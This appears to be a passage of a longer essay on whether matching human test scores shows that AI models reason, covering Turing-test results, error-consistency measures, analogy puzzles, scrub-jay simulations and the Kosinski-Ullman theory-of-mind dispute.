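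Several readers disagreed in the comments. One was shocked that Constantin could not tell how intelligent people were from casual conversation. The reader remembered judging new classmates within about a day, and said that the school's later ability groups had mostly matched those impressions, but conceded that memory is selective. Constantin replied that other people may ask more probing questions than she does, since she avoids subjects that might make someone uncomfortable. Her reply weakens her evidence considerably, because if she keeps to topics that everybody can handle, her conversations cannot reveal who would have struggled with harder ones.

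Another commenter argued that most people treat math as a separate skill and think informally about everything else, using a single picture of the world that GPT-2 lacked. Constantin answered that she meant arithmetic, such as adding fractions, which she considers central to what distinguishes people from other animals. But someone who cannot add fractions can still work out that if her sister has the car, she will need a lift to the station. A third reader asked for examples of online posts as incoherent as GPT-2's, because even careless human writing rarely contradicts itself in that way. This objection is strong because if people on autopilot produced text as GPT-2 did, they ought to make the same kinds of mistakes.

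The examples are much better evidence about readers than about speakers. They show that a person who is skimming may accept text that nothing has checked for consistency. It does not follow that people who write such text skip the checking too, just as a digital clock does not show that a mechanical one has no gears. Small talk also takes more thought than it seems to. To ask how somebody's mother is, one has to remember that she was ill and realize that she may since have died.

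Constantin's argument also depends on the premise that a text predictor only matches patterns. She wrote that explicit reasoning was generally beyond the machine learning of the time, which fits GPT-2's mistakes but not the models that followed. Researchers traced an unstated middle step when Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin. Such models also began by learning to predict text, so we can no longer assume that a language model wrote fluent text without reasoning. Anyone who uses a language model to argue that people talk without thinking has to choose an old, weak one, and the text those models produce does not hold up when people read it carefully.

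### Five minutes of conversation

Unlike Constantin's readers, who could not question GPT-2, interrogators in a Turing test can question the machine. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes a Turing test with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each interrogator questioned a person and a machine at the same time, for up to five minutes. If interrogators could not tell the machine from the person, they would pick the machine as the person half the time.

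Jones and Bergen tested three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Some models received brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, and background such as recent news. Others also received a *persona*, a character to play. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the person.

| Machine | Students | Online workers | Overall |
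|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with its persona to be human more often than they did the real people. One interrogator chose GPT-4.5 with 87% confidence because the real person gave off "human imitation vibes".

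The persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used slang, left out apostrophes, usually answered in fewer than five words and did not claim to know much. It doubled GPT-4.5's score without any change to the model. It also made the conversation easier, because someone who says little and admits to knowing little has few chances to make a revealing mistake. Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks cannot fully explain the result, since the machine has to seem more human than a real person each time. But the real person may lose for equally superficial reasons, such as sounding stiff.

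These results do not show that five minutes of conversation requires no reasoning. ELIZA is the only machine in the experiment that we can be confident does not reason about what people tell it, and it did not pass. Its 23% does not show that it seemed intelligent, since some interrogators judged it human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. GPT-4.5 passed, but it also does well on tests of hidden reasoning, so it may have reasoned during the conversation. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA but did no better, so the ability to reason is not enough to seem human.

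A machine also could not have passed by looking up whole conversations, even though these chats were much shorter than the hour that Block imagined, with a median of eight messages. If four of those came from the interrogator and averaged ten words each, then at Shieber's estimate of 5 bits a word, the interrogator could send about 10^60 different sequences of messages, or ten billion for every atom in the Earth. A machine therefore has to compose suitable replies to messages that nobody has prepared it for, though replying to a message like "what are you up to today" may take very little work.

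How much more it takes depends on what the interrogator asks. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined they would, in only 12%. They were most often right when they said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or when they tried a standard trick for making a chatbot ignore its instructions. An interrogator who spent the five minutes on new versions of the bat-and-ball problem would be giving a different test, and by 2025 a machine might have failed it by answering too many correctly to pass as a person. Interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it did not know something were among the most accurate.

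Hanson had predicted that as machines got better at babbling, people would try to set themselves apart. He thought they might put more value on talk that makes deep sense, but might also turn to very personal styles or references that only insiders understand. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have done better than the online workers because they could ask each other about new slang and where to have lunch on campus. Even so, most of the students picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student.

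## What matching human scores can and cannot show

Researchers often print a machine's score beside the average score of people who took the same test, and readers tend to infer too much from the comparison. A match does not show that the machine does the task as people do, as Guest and Martin illustrated with their two clocks. Nor does a lower score show that the machine lacks an ability people have, since a pupil who knows arithmetic well may get 40% on a test because she left her glasses at home.

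Someone who makes the first mistake will credit a machine with reasoning just because people reason to get the same score. Someone who makes the second will conclude from a bad score that a machine cannot reason, and may then cite the machine's next success as proof that the task it solved needs no reasoning.

### Performance and ability

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses a distinction from linguistics to warn against the second mistake. *Performance* is what a system does when tested, and *competence* is what it knows or can do. Babies drop their favorite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But in experiments, they stare longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface, so they do expect things to fall. They probably drop their toys only because they cannot yet control their hands.

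A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may fail to speak English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs but never the grammar.

Some comparisons are unfair to people. Invisible changes to a photograph made a network label a panda as a gibbon, and researchers have cited such changes as evidence that people and networks process images very differently. Firestone points out that the network receives the exact numbers in the image file, whereas a person sees a screen through an eye. Some of the changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display. Elsayed and colleagues therefore designed changes to fool networks whose input first passed through a simulated retina. For these networks to label a cat as a dog, the altered picture had to contain visibly doglike features,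 and people who saw it only briefly also called it a dog.

Other comparisons are unfair to machines. One network labeled a meaningless pattern of bars a "crossword puzzle", a label no person would give unprompted. The network had to choose from a fixed list that did not include "some gray bars". Zhou and Firestone put people under the same restriction, offering them "crossword puzzle" alongside labels such as "bagel" and "starfish". People agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. The result is modest, but it shows that the label was not arbitrary.

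Firestone also described a difference that he thought no such excuse could explain. Kim and colleagues had trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all did little better than guessing. Blurry vision could not explain this, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. Kim and colleagues suggested that abstract visual reasoning probably depends on feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones. Their networks had no feedback and at most six layers. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues got high accuracy on the same kind of problem with ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers and no feedback (*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, 2021). Firestone's rules had correctly ruled out several bad explanations, but the nine networks' failure did not extend to networks in general. ResNet-50's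 success also shows that these particular problems do not require feedback, though other problems about sameness might.

### Comparing mistakes instead of scores

Two solvers with the same score may get different questions wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use this to detect differences in method that a score hides. They count how often two solvers agree, meaning that both get an item right or both get it wrong, and compare the count with what chance would produce. If the solvers have accuracies p1 and p2 and their mistakes are unrelated, the proportion of items on which they should agree is

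p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. *Error consistency*, which statisticians call Cohen's kappa, is then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two solvers each get 80 of 100 questions right. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the questions, or 68. If they actually agree on 76, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Both then miss eight of the same questions, compared with four expected by chance. If they missed the same 20, kappa would be 1.

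Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar mistakes are necessary but not sufficient for a similar method. However, they may not be necessary. If two people add by the same school method and each slips at random, their mistakes will be unrelated and kappa will be about zero. A machine's agreement with people should therefore be compared with how well people agree with one another, not with a perfect score of 1.

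The experiment used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. One of the networks, CORnet-S, has a design inspired by the brain, and its makers had called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognizes objects.

| Pair | Kappa |
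|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet (2012) | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

The networks made nearly the same mistakes as each other, whether or not their design was inspired by the brain. Their mistakes overlapped with human mistakes barely more than expected by chance.

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 kinds of altered image (*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, 2021). By then the best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of them. On 12 of the 17, a large gap in error consistency remained, and the more accurate networks did not make more humanlike mistakes. On the other five, which included sketches and silhouettes, mistakes became more humanlike as accuracy rose. Noisy Student, which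 learned from 300 million images, beat people's overall accuracy by a wide margin but did poorly on error consistency. CLIP, which learned from a similar number of images (400 million, with captions), came close to people on both measures.

Newer models have narrowed the gap without closing it. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 for a range of vision models compared with people. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) likewise finds that models' errors on chart-reading tests resemble people's much less than people's errors resemble one another's. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculates that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the measure is often too noisy to rank one model above another.

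*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, tested 20 models and 153 people on questions about pictures. The highest agreement between a model and the majority of people was a kappa of about 0.4, while a single person's agreement with the majority of the others reached 0.63. The most accurate model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, got 93.5% right, compared with 81.0% for people under the best conditions.

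Unequal scores explain part of such a gap. A solver at 93.5% and another at 81% must disagree on at least 12.5% of the items, so their kappa cannot exceed 0.46, even if the weaker solver also misses every item the better one misses. A machine that is much better than people will therefore look unlike them on this measure, whatever method it uses.

### A closed shape, seen through a keyhole

Comparing mistakes can show that two methods differ, but not what either method is. Funke and colleagues went further and built a system that could not use the method thought to be necessary for the task.

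The task was to tell whether an image contained a closed shape. Each image showed a figure with three to nine straight sides, either closed or with a gap, among distracting lines. Psychologists believe that people solve such problems by *contour integration*, which joins pieces of line into a whole. The task seems to require it, since no single piece of an outline shows whether the rest closes up. People got 88% right and the neural network ResNet-50 got 99.95%, but these scores alone don't show that the network had learned what a closed shape is.

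Funke and colleagues then trained BagNet-33, a version of ResNet-50 that sees an image only as separate patches, each 33 pixels wide in an image 256 pixels wide. It cannot follow an outline from one patch to another, yet it scored close to 90%. Maps of the patches that influenced it most revealed a shortcut. Open figures sometimes had a short side with a loose end. The distracting lines also had loose ends, but they were all longer than a patch. A short line with a loose end in a single patch therefore showed that the figure was open.

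So these images do not require contour integration, but the task still might, because adding short distracting lines would remove this clue. When Funke and colleagues used distractors that often had shorter lines, BagNet failed. ResNet-50 still did well, which suggests that it had not relied on the same clue. But ResNet-50 fell nearly to chance when the lines changed color or thickness, whereas people scored 91% with white lines instead of black. People, ResNet-50 and BagNet probably reached their similar scores by different methods.

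Funke and colleagues were careful not to conclude too much from ResNet-50's failure on the altered lines. The failure suggests that the network solved the task differently from people. But the network had been trained only on black lines of one thickness, so, as Firestone would insist, the failure does not prove that it had learned nothing about closed shapes.

### The dispute over letter strings

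The same difficulty arose when psychologists compared people and language models on analogies. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people say *i j k m*. Hofstadter devised puzzles like this one as a simple setting for studying how people see one situation as similar to another.

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave several kinds of letter puzzle to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates. Some involved finding the next letter in a sequence, and others involved sorting or correcting a sequence. GPT-3 scored above the students' average on most kinds, and the team concluded that it seemed to have acquired the ability to reason by analogy. Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on the many alphabetical sequences in its training text.

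To test whether GPT-3 could reason, Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave it letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet beginning *x y l k w b f z t n j*. If *x y l k* changes to *x y l w*, then *f z t n* should change to *f z t j*, because the last letter is replaced by the next one in that alphabet. Hodel and West also tested people, but only to confirm that the puzzles were sound. They did not use the human score as a standard for deciding whether GPT-3 could reason, which avoids many of the problems with comparing human and machine scores.

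In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) compared people and GPT models on puzzles with altered alphabets. They moved between 2 and 20 letters, or replaced the alphabet with a row of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got much worse as the alphabet became stranger. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. The difference was less clear on harder puzzles, such as those that also reversed the sequence. On one type of harder puzzle, people got 36% right and GPT-4 got 27%.

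In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the models' difficulty was with counting. To use an unfamiliar alphabet, a model must work out each letter's position, and language models were known to count badly. When the team let GPT-4 write and run short programs, it used them to find the letters' positions and did about as well as people. Its mistakes also looked reasonable. Of these, 46% followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of the human mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Webb and colleagues conceded that people do not need to write a program to count letters.

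The reply makes good use of the distinction between performance and ability, but its experiment changed two things at once. GPT-4 without programs was told to give only its answer, while the version with programs usually wrote out its reasoning, so the improvement may have come partly from the written steps. Lewis and Mitchell had also made their models answer immediately, because they were testing a claim about that condition. Their human participants had 20 to 30 minutes for 14 puzzles. We therefore can't tell from either experiment whether the models failed to find the analogy or found it but could not apply it in the space allowed.

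Webb's team had also invented puzzles in which the solver always fills in the bottom right corner of a three-by-three grid of digits. GPT-4 got 81% of these right and people got 72%. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random position, people got 77%, but GPT-4 dropped to 48%, even though it could identify where the blank was. Counting explains this drop poorly, because the puzzles didn't require counting a long list. One possibility is that a model trained to continue text does best when the answer comes last. That could be a superficial obstacle that hides GPT-4's ability to solve the puzzles, or it could mean that GPT-4 had learned to extend patterns without grasping the rules behind the grid.

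By 2026 at least one language model had overtaken the human average. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, reran the scrambled-alphabet puzzles with five newer models. On the harder set, where the relevant letters stand two places apart, GPT-5.4 got 97.33% right and GLM-5.3 got 29.50%, compared with a human average of 51.5% in the earlier study. All the puzzles used one scrambled alphabet, and similar puzzles had been public since 2023, so the newer models may have been trained on them. Even so, GPT-5.4's score makes it hard to argue that language models as a class cannot solve these puzzles.

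People got nearly half the harder puzzles wrong, but nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason by analogy. They may have lost their place in the alphabet or settled for a simpler rule. We should consider the same explanations for GLM-5.3's mistakes before concluding that it cannot reason by analogy.

### When people and models fail the same logic problems

Many people accept the argument that because all nurses drink water and some people who drink water own bicycles, some nurses own bicycles. It is invalid, since the bicycle owners might all be plumbers. Far fewer people accept an argument of the same form when it concludes that some nurses are newborn babies. Psychologists call this a *content effect*, because what an argument is about changes how people judge its logic. In one classic experiment, people accepted about 90% of the invalid arguments that had believable conclusions.

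In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave new problems of this kind to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Both groups judged arguments more accurately when logic and common belief agreed. Even among arguments of the same type, those that people found harder tended to be harder for the models.

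Lampinen and colleagues also used a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule says that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Checking the rule requires turning over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it, but most people choose D and 3. When the cards instead describe drinkers and the rule is a minimum age for alcohol, many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The researchers found a similar advantage for realistic rules in people and in most of the models. The models were generally more accurate than the people, who did no better than chance overall, though people who took longer did better.

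Such sensitivity to content is poor evidence that a solver *cannot* reason, because people show it too. Critics often treat it as a sign that a model is not reasoning, since an argument's validity does not depend on whether it mentions nurses. They may be right about a particular answer, because somebody who accepts the argument about bicycles has probably judged the conclusion without checking the logic. But on easier problems, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, both people and models usually followed the logic even when it contradicted their beliefs.

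The shared mistakes do not prove a shared method either. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they pick up many human beliefs about what is likely. A person may stop checking an argument once its conclusion sounds right, while a model may favor the same conclusion because similar sentences are common in its training text. These could turn out to be versions of one process, and Lampinen and colleagues hope models will help explain the human effect. But the answers would look the same whether or not the process was shared.

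### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers first have to give people and machines comparable conditions and report them. When Kang and colleagues showed people a picture for 80 milliseconds before asking the question, people got 67% right. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81%. Thirteen of the 20 models beat 67%, but only six beat 81%. Of 101 papers that introduced tests of this kind, 52 gave no human score, and only one mentioned a time limit. Kang and colleagues could not reproduce the published human score of 99% on V*, a test that involves small details in large images. Their participants got at most 61%, probably because they could not zoom in.

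The choice of items can favor one side as well. Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until people could barely recognize the objects in them, then cropped them slightly more. The share of people who recognized the object fell by 71 percentage points, while machines' accuracy on the same crops fell by only 14. Because the researchers had used people to find the crops, the results may only have seemed to show that people depend on crucial details in a way that machines do not. When Funke and colleagues let a network find its own smallest recognizable crops, its confidence in the right answer fell by 99 points at the next cut.

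The letter-string problems should be checked for side demands, such as counting, that are not part of the ability being tested. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that such demands can hide a model's abilities. A researcher who removes a side demand should change nothing else, because otherwise the improvement will be as hard to interpret as GPT-4's.

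When scores do match, researchers can run two further tests, both drawn from the closed-shapes example. One is to change features that should not matter, such as the color of the lines, without retraining the machine. The other is to test a system that lacks the ability in question by design, like BagNet-33 or the single-paragraph reader for HotpotQA. If the restricted system scores nearly as well, the original match is weak evidence about how the first machine solves the task. Researchers can then check whether the machine and people make the same individual mistakes, using the agreement between two people as the standard.

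The human standard has to come from real people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the habit of measuring other minds against an inflated view of our own "anthropofabulation". A model that accepts 60% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions makes many logical errors, but fewer than the people in the classic experiment, who accepted 90%.

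## Whether tests of mind-reading require mind-reading

A western scrub jay that has buried food in front of another jay often comes back when it is alone and moves the food. Jays steal from each other, so moving the food helps protect it. Some researchers took this behavior as evidence that the jay understands what its rival saw and therefore knows. Psychologists call this ability *theory of mind*, or mind-reading. It means attributing beliefs, wishes and other mental states to others, and using them to predict what others will do.

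The usual test for children is the *false-belief test*. In one version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, but a child who thinks only about where the marble is will say the box. Children generally start to pass between the ages of four and six.

Jays can't answer questions about Sally, so researchers have to judge them by what they do with their food. A good way to test whether that behavior requires mind-reading is to build something that certainly can't read minds and see whether it behaves the same way.

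### A simulated jay

Before 2012, the two main explanations of why jays move their food were that they reason about what other birds know and that they follow rules learned from experience. Critics of the second said it needed a new rule for every new experiment. Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, proposed a third, that the birds are stressed and lose track of where their food is. They wrote a program that simulates such a bird and ran it through two experiments that others had done with real jays.

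In those experiments, a jay got a bowl of worms and some ice-cube trays to hide them in. Several hours later it got the trays back and could dig up the worms in private. Jays moved a larger share of their worms to new places if another bird had watched them hide the worms. They moved more if the watching bird was dominant than if it was subordinate, and they seemed to move more from the tray that had been nearer to that bird.

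The simulated bird works like this:

1. It hides as many worms as the real birds did. It tends to avoid slots where it remembers hiding something, and it prefers the tray farther from an onlooker. This preference is the only rule it is supposed to have learned from experience.
2. An onlooker causes stress, and stress makes the bird hide things more. After hiding a worm, a watched bird may therefore dig it up at once and hide it again. The setting that controls this is twice as high for a dominant onlooker as for a subordinate one.
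3. Each act of hiding leaves a memory, which is stronger the more often and the more recently the bird has used that slot. The memory remains after the worm has gone, so a bird that has moved its worms around remembers many slots that are now empty.
4. Hours later, the bird searches mainly where its memories of hiding are strongest. If it was watched earlier, it finds more empty slots.
5. Whenever it finds a worm, it works out what share of its searches in that tray have failed, giving more weight to stronger memories. If the share is above 0.6, it moves the worm elsewhere.

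Suppose a watched bird hid five worms and then moved each twice. It remembers fifteen slots, ten of them empty. If all the memories are equally strong and it searches every slot, two thirds of its searches fail, which is above the threshold. A bird that hid five worms in private and did not move them remembers five slots and finds a worm in each.

The simulated birds reproduced all three patterns, although during the second session they had no record of whether anyone had watched them or who it was. The effect of distance appeared because a watched bird puts only about a quarter of its worms in the near tray, so its searches there fail more often and it moves a larger share of what it finds.

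The researchers adjusted the settings until the simulated birds matched the real ones, which is less impressive than predicting the results in advance. But they used the same memory settings and stress threshold for both experiments, and say that the results depended only mildly on the exact values. They rightly concluded only that these particular results do not require theory of mind, not that jays lack it.

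Other results were already hard for the model to explain. *Thinking of Oneself as Someone*, a 2026 paper on self-representation, describes an experiment in which a jay hid food in one tray while one bird watched and in another tray while a different bird watched. When the first onlooker was present later, the jay often moved the food that this bird had seen it hide and left the other tray alone. To explain this, van der Vaart and colleagues suggested that seeing a particular onlooker might bring back the stress of hiding food in front of it. That is possible, but a model that needs such additions starts to resemble the collections of special rules it was meant to replace.

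### Testing the stress explanation on real birds

The model made predictions that nobody had built into it from data on real jays. One was that any cause of stress should make jays move more food, even if no other bird is involved. Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested this prediction on eight jays. Clayton had helped to discover the behavior.

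The experimenters let each jay hide up to 20 peanuts in private and then stole them all, about 14 per jay on average. They then returned the tray, along with a new tray and 40 more peanuts. In a comparison trial, each jay got back a tray it had seen before but had never been able to hide food in, so finding it empty should not have been a surprise. If stress makes jays hide more, they should have hidden more peanuts after the theft than in the comparison trial, but there was no significant difference. The jays had apparently noticed the theft, because they put a smaller share of the new peanuts in the robbed tray than in the comparison tray.

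With only eight birds, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Thom and Clayton also did not measure stress, and the jays were hiding new peanuts rather than moving old ones. The model attributes hiding and moving to the same urge, so the result counts against it as it stands. Giving the bird two separate urges could make the model fit the result, but it would also make the model more complicated.

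Their other experiment is harder to explain with the model. Each jay hid peanut halves in the same tray twice, once while another jay watched and once in private, and marks on the nuts distinguished the two sets. Later, when alone, the jay moved more of the nuts it had hidden while watched than of those it had hidden in private. Whether the simulated bird moves a worm depends on how often its searches in that tray have failed, and this rule gives no preference to the watched nuts over the others in the same tray.

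These results make the stress explanation unlikely, but they don't show that jays read minds. *After 150 years of watching* describes a simpler explanation from Penn and Povinelli, that jays have learned to move food if another bird watched them hide it. A jay could do that by remembering that another bird was there, without any idea of what the bird knew.

The simulation's success was a reason to run an experiment, but it was not enough by itself to show how jays work. Van der Vaart told Audubon that no model can prove that a behavior is as simple as it seems. The simulated bird certainly had no theory of mind, though we can't be that sure about most machines in these disputes. But it reproduced only a few patterns of behavior, and real jays turned out to do something it could not.

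It also matters whether the behavior is reliable enough to need explaining. *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* (Amodio, Farrar and colleagues, 2021), which Clayton also worked on, reports five experiments on a related species, including repeats of earlier work. In the first, seven jays could hide food in a tray that an onlooker could see or in one that it could not. They showed no clear preference for the hidden tray, even when the onlooker had not already eaten its fill of that food. This does not undermine the finding about scrub jays, which Thom and Clayton had replicated, but it is a reason to be cautious about basing theories of the mind on a few birds.

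### Morgan's canon

Many people who study animal behavior would have favored the explanation based on the simulated bird from the start because of *Morgan's canon*. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that we should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of his dog, which learned to open a gate after lifting the latch with its head by accident. Once learned, the trick looked like an understanding of latches.

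In *Against Morgan's Canon*, the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick objects that the canon guards only against crediting animals with too much, and that always preferring the lower explanation makes people more likely to credit them with too little. When Karl von Frisch proposed that honeybees tell each other where to find food by dancing, a simpler explanation was that bees follow the scent of those returning. He took decades to establish that he was right, and Fitzpatrick suspects he would never have done so if he had accepted the simpler explanation at the start.

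Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a rule that treats both sides alike, under which we accept an explanation only if the evidence favors it over the alternatives. In 2012, researchers following this rule would have suspended judgment about the jays, because stress and mind-reading both fitted the experiments that van der Vaart and colleagues had simulated. A strict follower of the canon would have accepted the stress explanation and then had to give it up a year later.

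### Kosinski's dilemma

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) apply Morgan's canon to a dispute about machines, though they concede that the canon may lack justification. The dispute began in February 2023, when Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that GPT-3.5 could pass false-belief tests about as well as nine-year-old children.

In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Sam would believe the bag was full of chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 predicted that John would look for the cat in the basket.

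Kosinski argued that if the tests are valid, such results should lead us to concede that language models have theory of mind. If we are sure that the models do not have it, he argued, we have to doubt the tests, and with them a good deal of research on children. He accepted that the models have the ability. The choice is again among three incompatible claims, this time about mind-reading instead of reasoning.

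Within weeks, the psychologist Tomer Ullman denied that the models had really passed. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he made small changes to Kosinski's stories that should have changed the answers. GPT-3.5 usually still gave the original answers.

| Story | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability it gave that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original: Sam can't see into the bag and reads the label | She believes it holds chocolate (correct) | 99% |
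| The bag is transparent | She believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | She believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it holds popcorn | She believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the label herself | She believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| Mark, who moved the cat to the box, comes back too | Mark thinks it is in the basket | 99% |

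The wording of the question also mattered. When the bag was transparent and Ullman had the model complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating and is delighted to have found, the model favored popcorn.

Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right but fails at 213 × 261, it has probably memorized the easy answers, and it would be silly to report that it has mastered 99% of multiplication. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, replies that Ullman altered only two of his 40 tasks, and that a model may fail the story about the transparent bag because it does not understand transparency. That could explain one row of the table, but it does not explain why a model would answer as if Mark had forgotten where he put the cat.

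Kosinski nevertheless improved his test in the way the criticism suggested. In his 2024 version, each of the 40 tasks has eight stories: one with a false belief, three close variants in which the character knows the truth, and the same four with the objects or places swapped. A model solves a task only if it correctly answers all 16 questions, two per story. Someone who guessed between two words each time would solve a task once in 65,536 attempts on average, and a model that always assumes the character is mistaken would fail every task.

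The stricter test lowered GPT-3.5's score much more than GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 had originally solved 90% of the tasks, but it solved 60% after Kosinski revised the stories and 20% after he added the variants. GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 75%, about the level of a six-year-old. Ullman was therefore right that GPT-3.5 had passed the first test largely without following what the characters knew, but that explanation fits GPT-4 much less well.

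### Why a test can be valid for children and not for machines

Ullman expected later models to pass his altered tests too, so he also argued that the dilemma is false. We can trust the tests for children and still doubt a machine that passes them, because their answers are not all we know about them. Children hear far less language than a model is trained on, and we have reason to think they are built differently. People make such distinctions all the time. For example, it isn't rude to ignore a recorded message, triggered by a sensor, that tells us to have a nice day.

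This seems right, because what a test requires can depend on who is taking it. A person has to work out a long multiplication that a phone could look up. Similarly, a four-year-old has heard few false-belief stories and may need mind-reading to get one right, while a model trained on many descriptions of the test may not.

However, the argument only justifies doubt. It doesn't show that a particular model passes by some other method, and it is weaker for stories unlike any in the training text. Ullman accepts that a machine could in principle have theory of mind, but some critics rule it out for language models in advance because the models have no body or social life. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, point out that if this is right, no behavior could count as evidence that a model reasons about beliefs. They suggest using many different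 kinds of test and crediting a model with the ability if we would credit a person who passed the same tests.

### How much language alone could teach

Trott and colleagues used GPT-3 to estimate how much of people's success on false-belief tests could come from exposure to language. Children hear sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies", and some psychologists think this helps them learn that beliefs can differ from reality. GPT-3 had no inborn ideas about people and no experience of them beyond text, so a learner could in principle match its success on these tests by learning from language alone.

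One study tested GPT-3 and people on 192 versions of 12 new stories. In half of the versions, a character saw somebody move an object, and in the other half the character was out of the room when it was moved. Each person read one story and completed a sentence such as "Sean thinks the book is in the". GPT-3 favored the correct place 74.5% of the time, and people named it 82.7% of the time.

For their main result, Trott and colleagues first predicted people's answers from how strongly GPT-3 favored one place over the other, along with details of the wording. They then added whether the character had seen the move. If people had relied only on the patterns in language that GPT-3 had picked up, this addition would not have improved the predictions. It improved them considerably, so people were responding to what the character knew in a way that GPT-3 did not capture.

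The gap in accuracy between people and GPT-3 depends on which participants are counted. Trott and colleagues used only 613 of their 1,156 participants, mostly because the others had failed attention checks. If they had kept everybody who named one of the two places, people would have scored 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. They had chosen the exclusions before the study, and it is reasonable to leave out people who had not read the story. Still, a test that many careless readers fail is a poor measure of whether those readers can read minds.

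It is also unclear whether GPT-3's performance overestimates or underestimates what language can teach. It was trained on more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard, so a child might learn much less from language alone. But a better learner might have found patterns that GPT-3 missed, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The result therefore can't establish that people need anything besides language. Even a perfect match with human performance would show only that people could have learned the skill from language, since they might reach the same answers another way.

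### Newer models and altered stories

Later models do better. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, found that even GPT-4 beat adults at questions with six levels of mental states ("I think that you believe that she knows" has three). *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models trained to reason in writing perform more consistently when researchers alter the tests. However, Gong and colleagues found that turning on such reasoning sometimes lowered scores on standard tests.

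Passing an altered test is weaker evidence now than it would have been in 2023. Ullman's stories have been public for years, and he had warned that publishing a list of alterations would help models learn to pass the altered tests. In the 2026 study, some reasoning models' outputs described a story as "a classic example of a false belief test". A model that recognizes the test may give the expected answer without thinking about the characters. But recognizing the test does not show that a model cannot read minds, since psychology students also recognize it and can still read minds.

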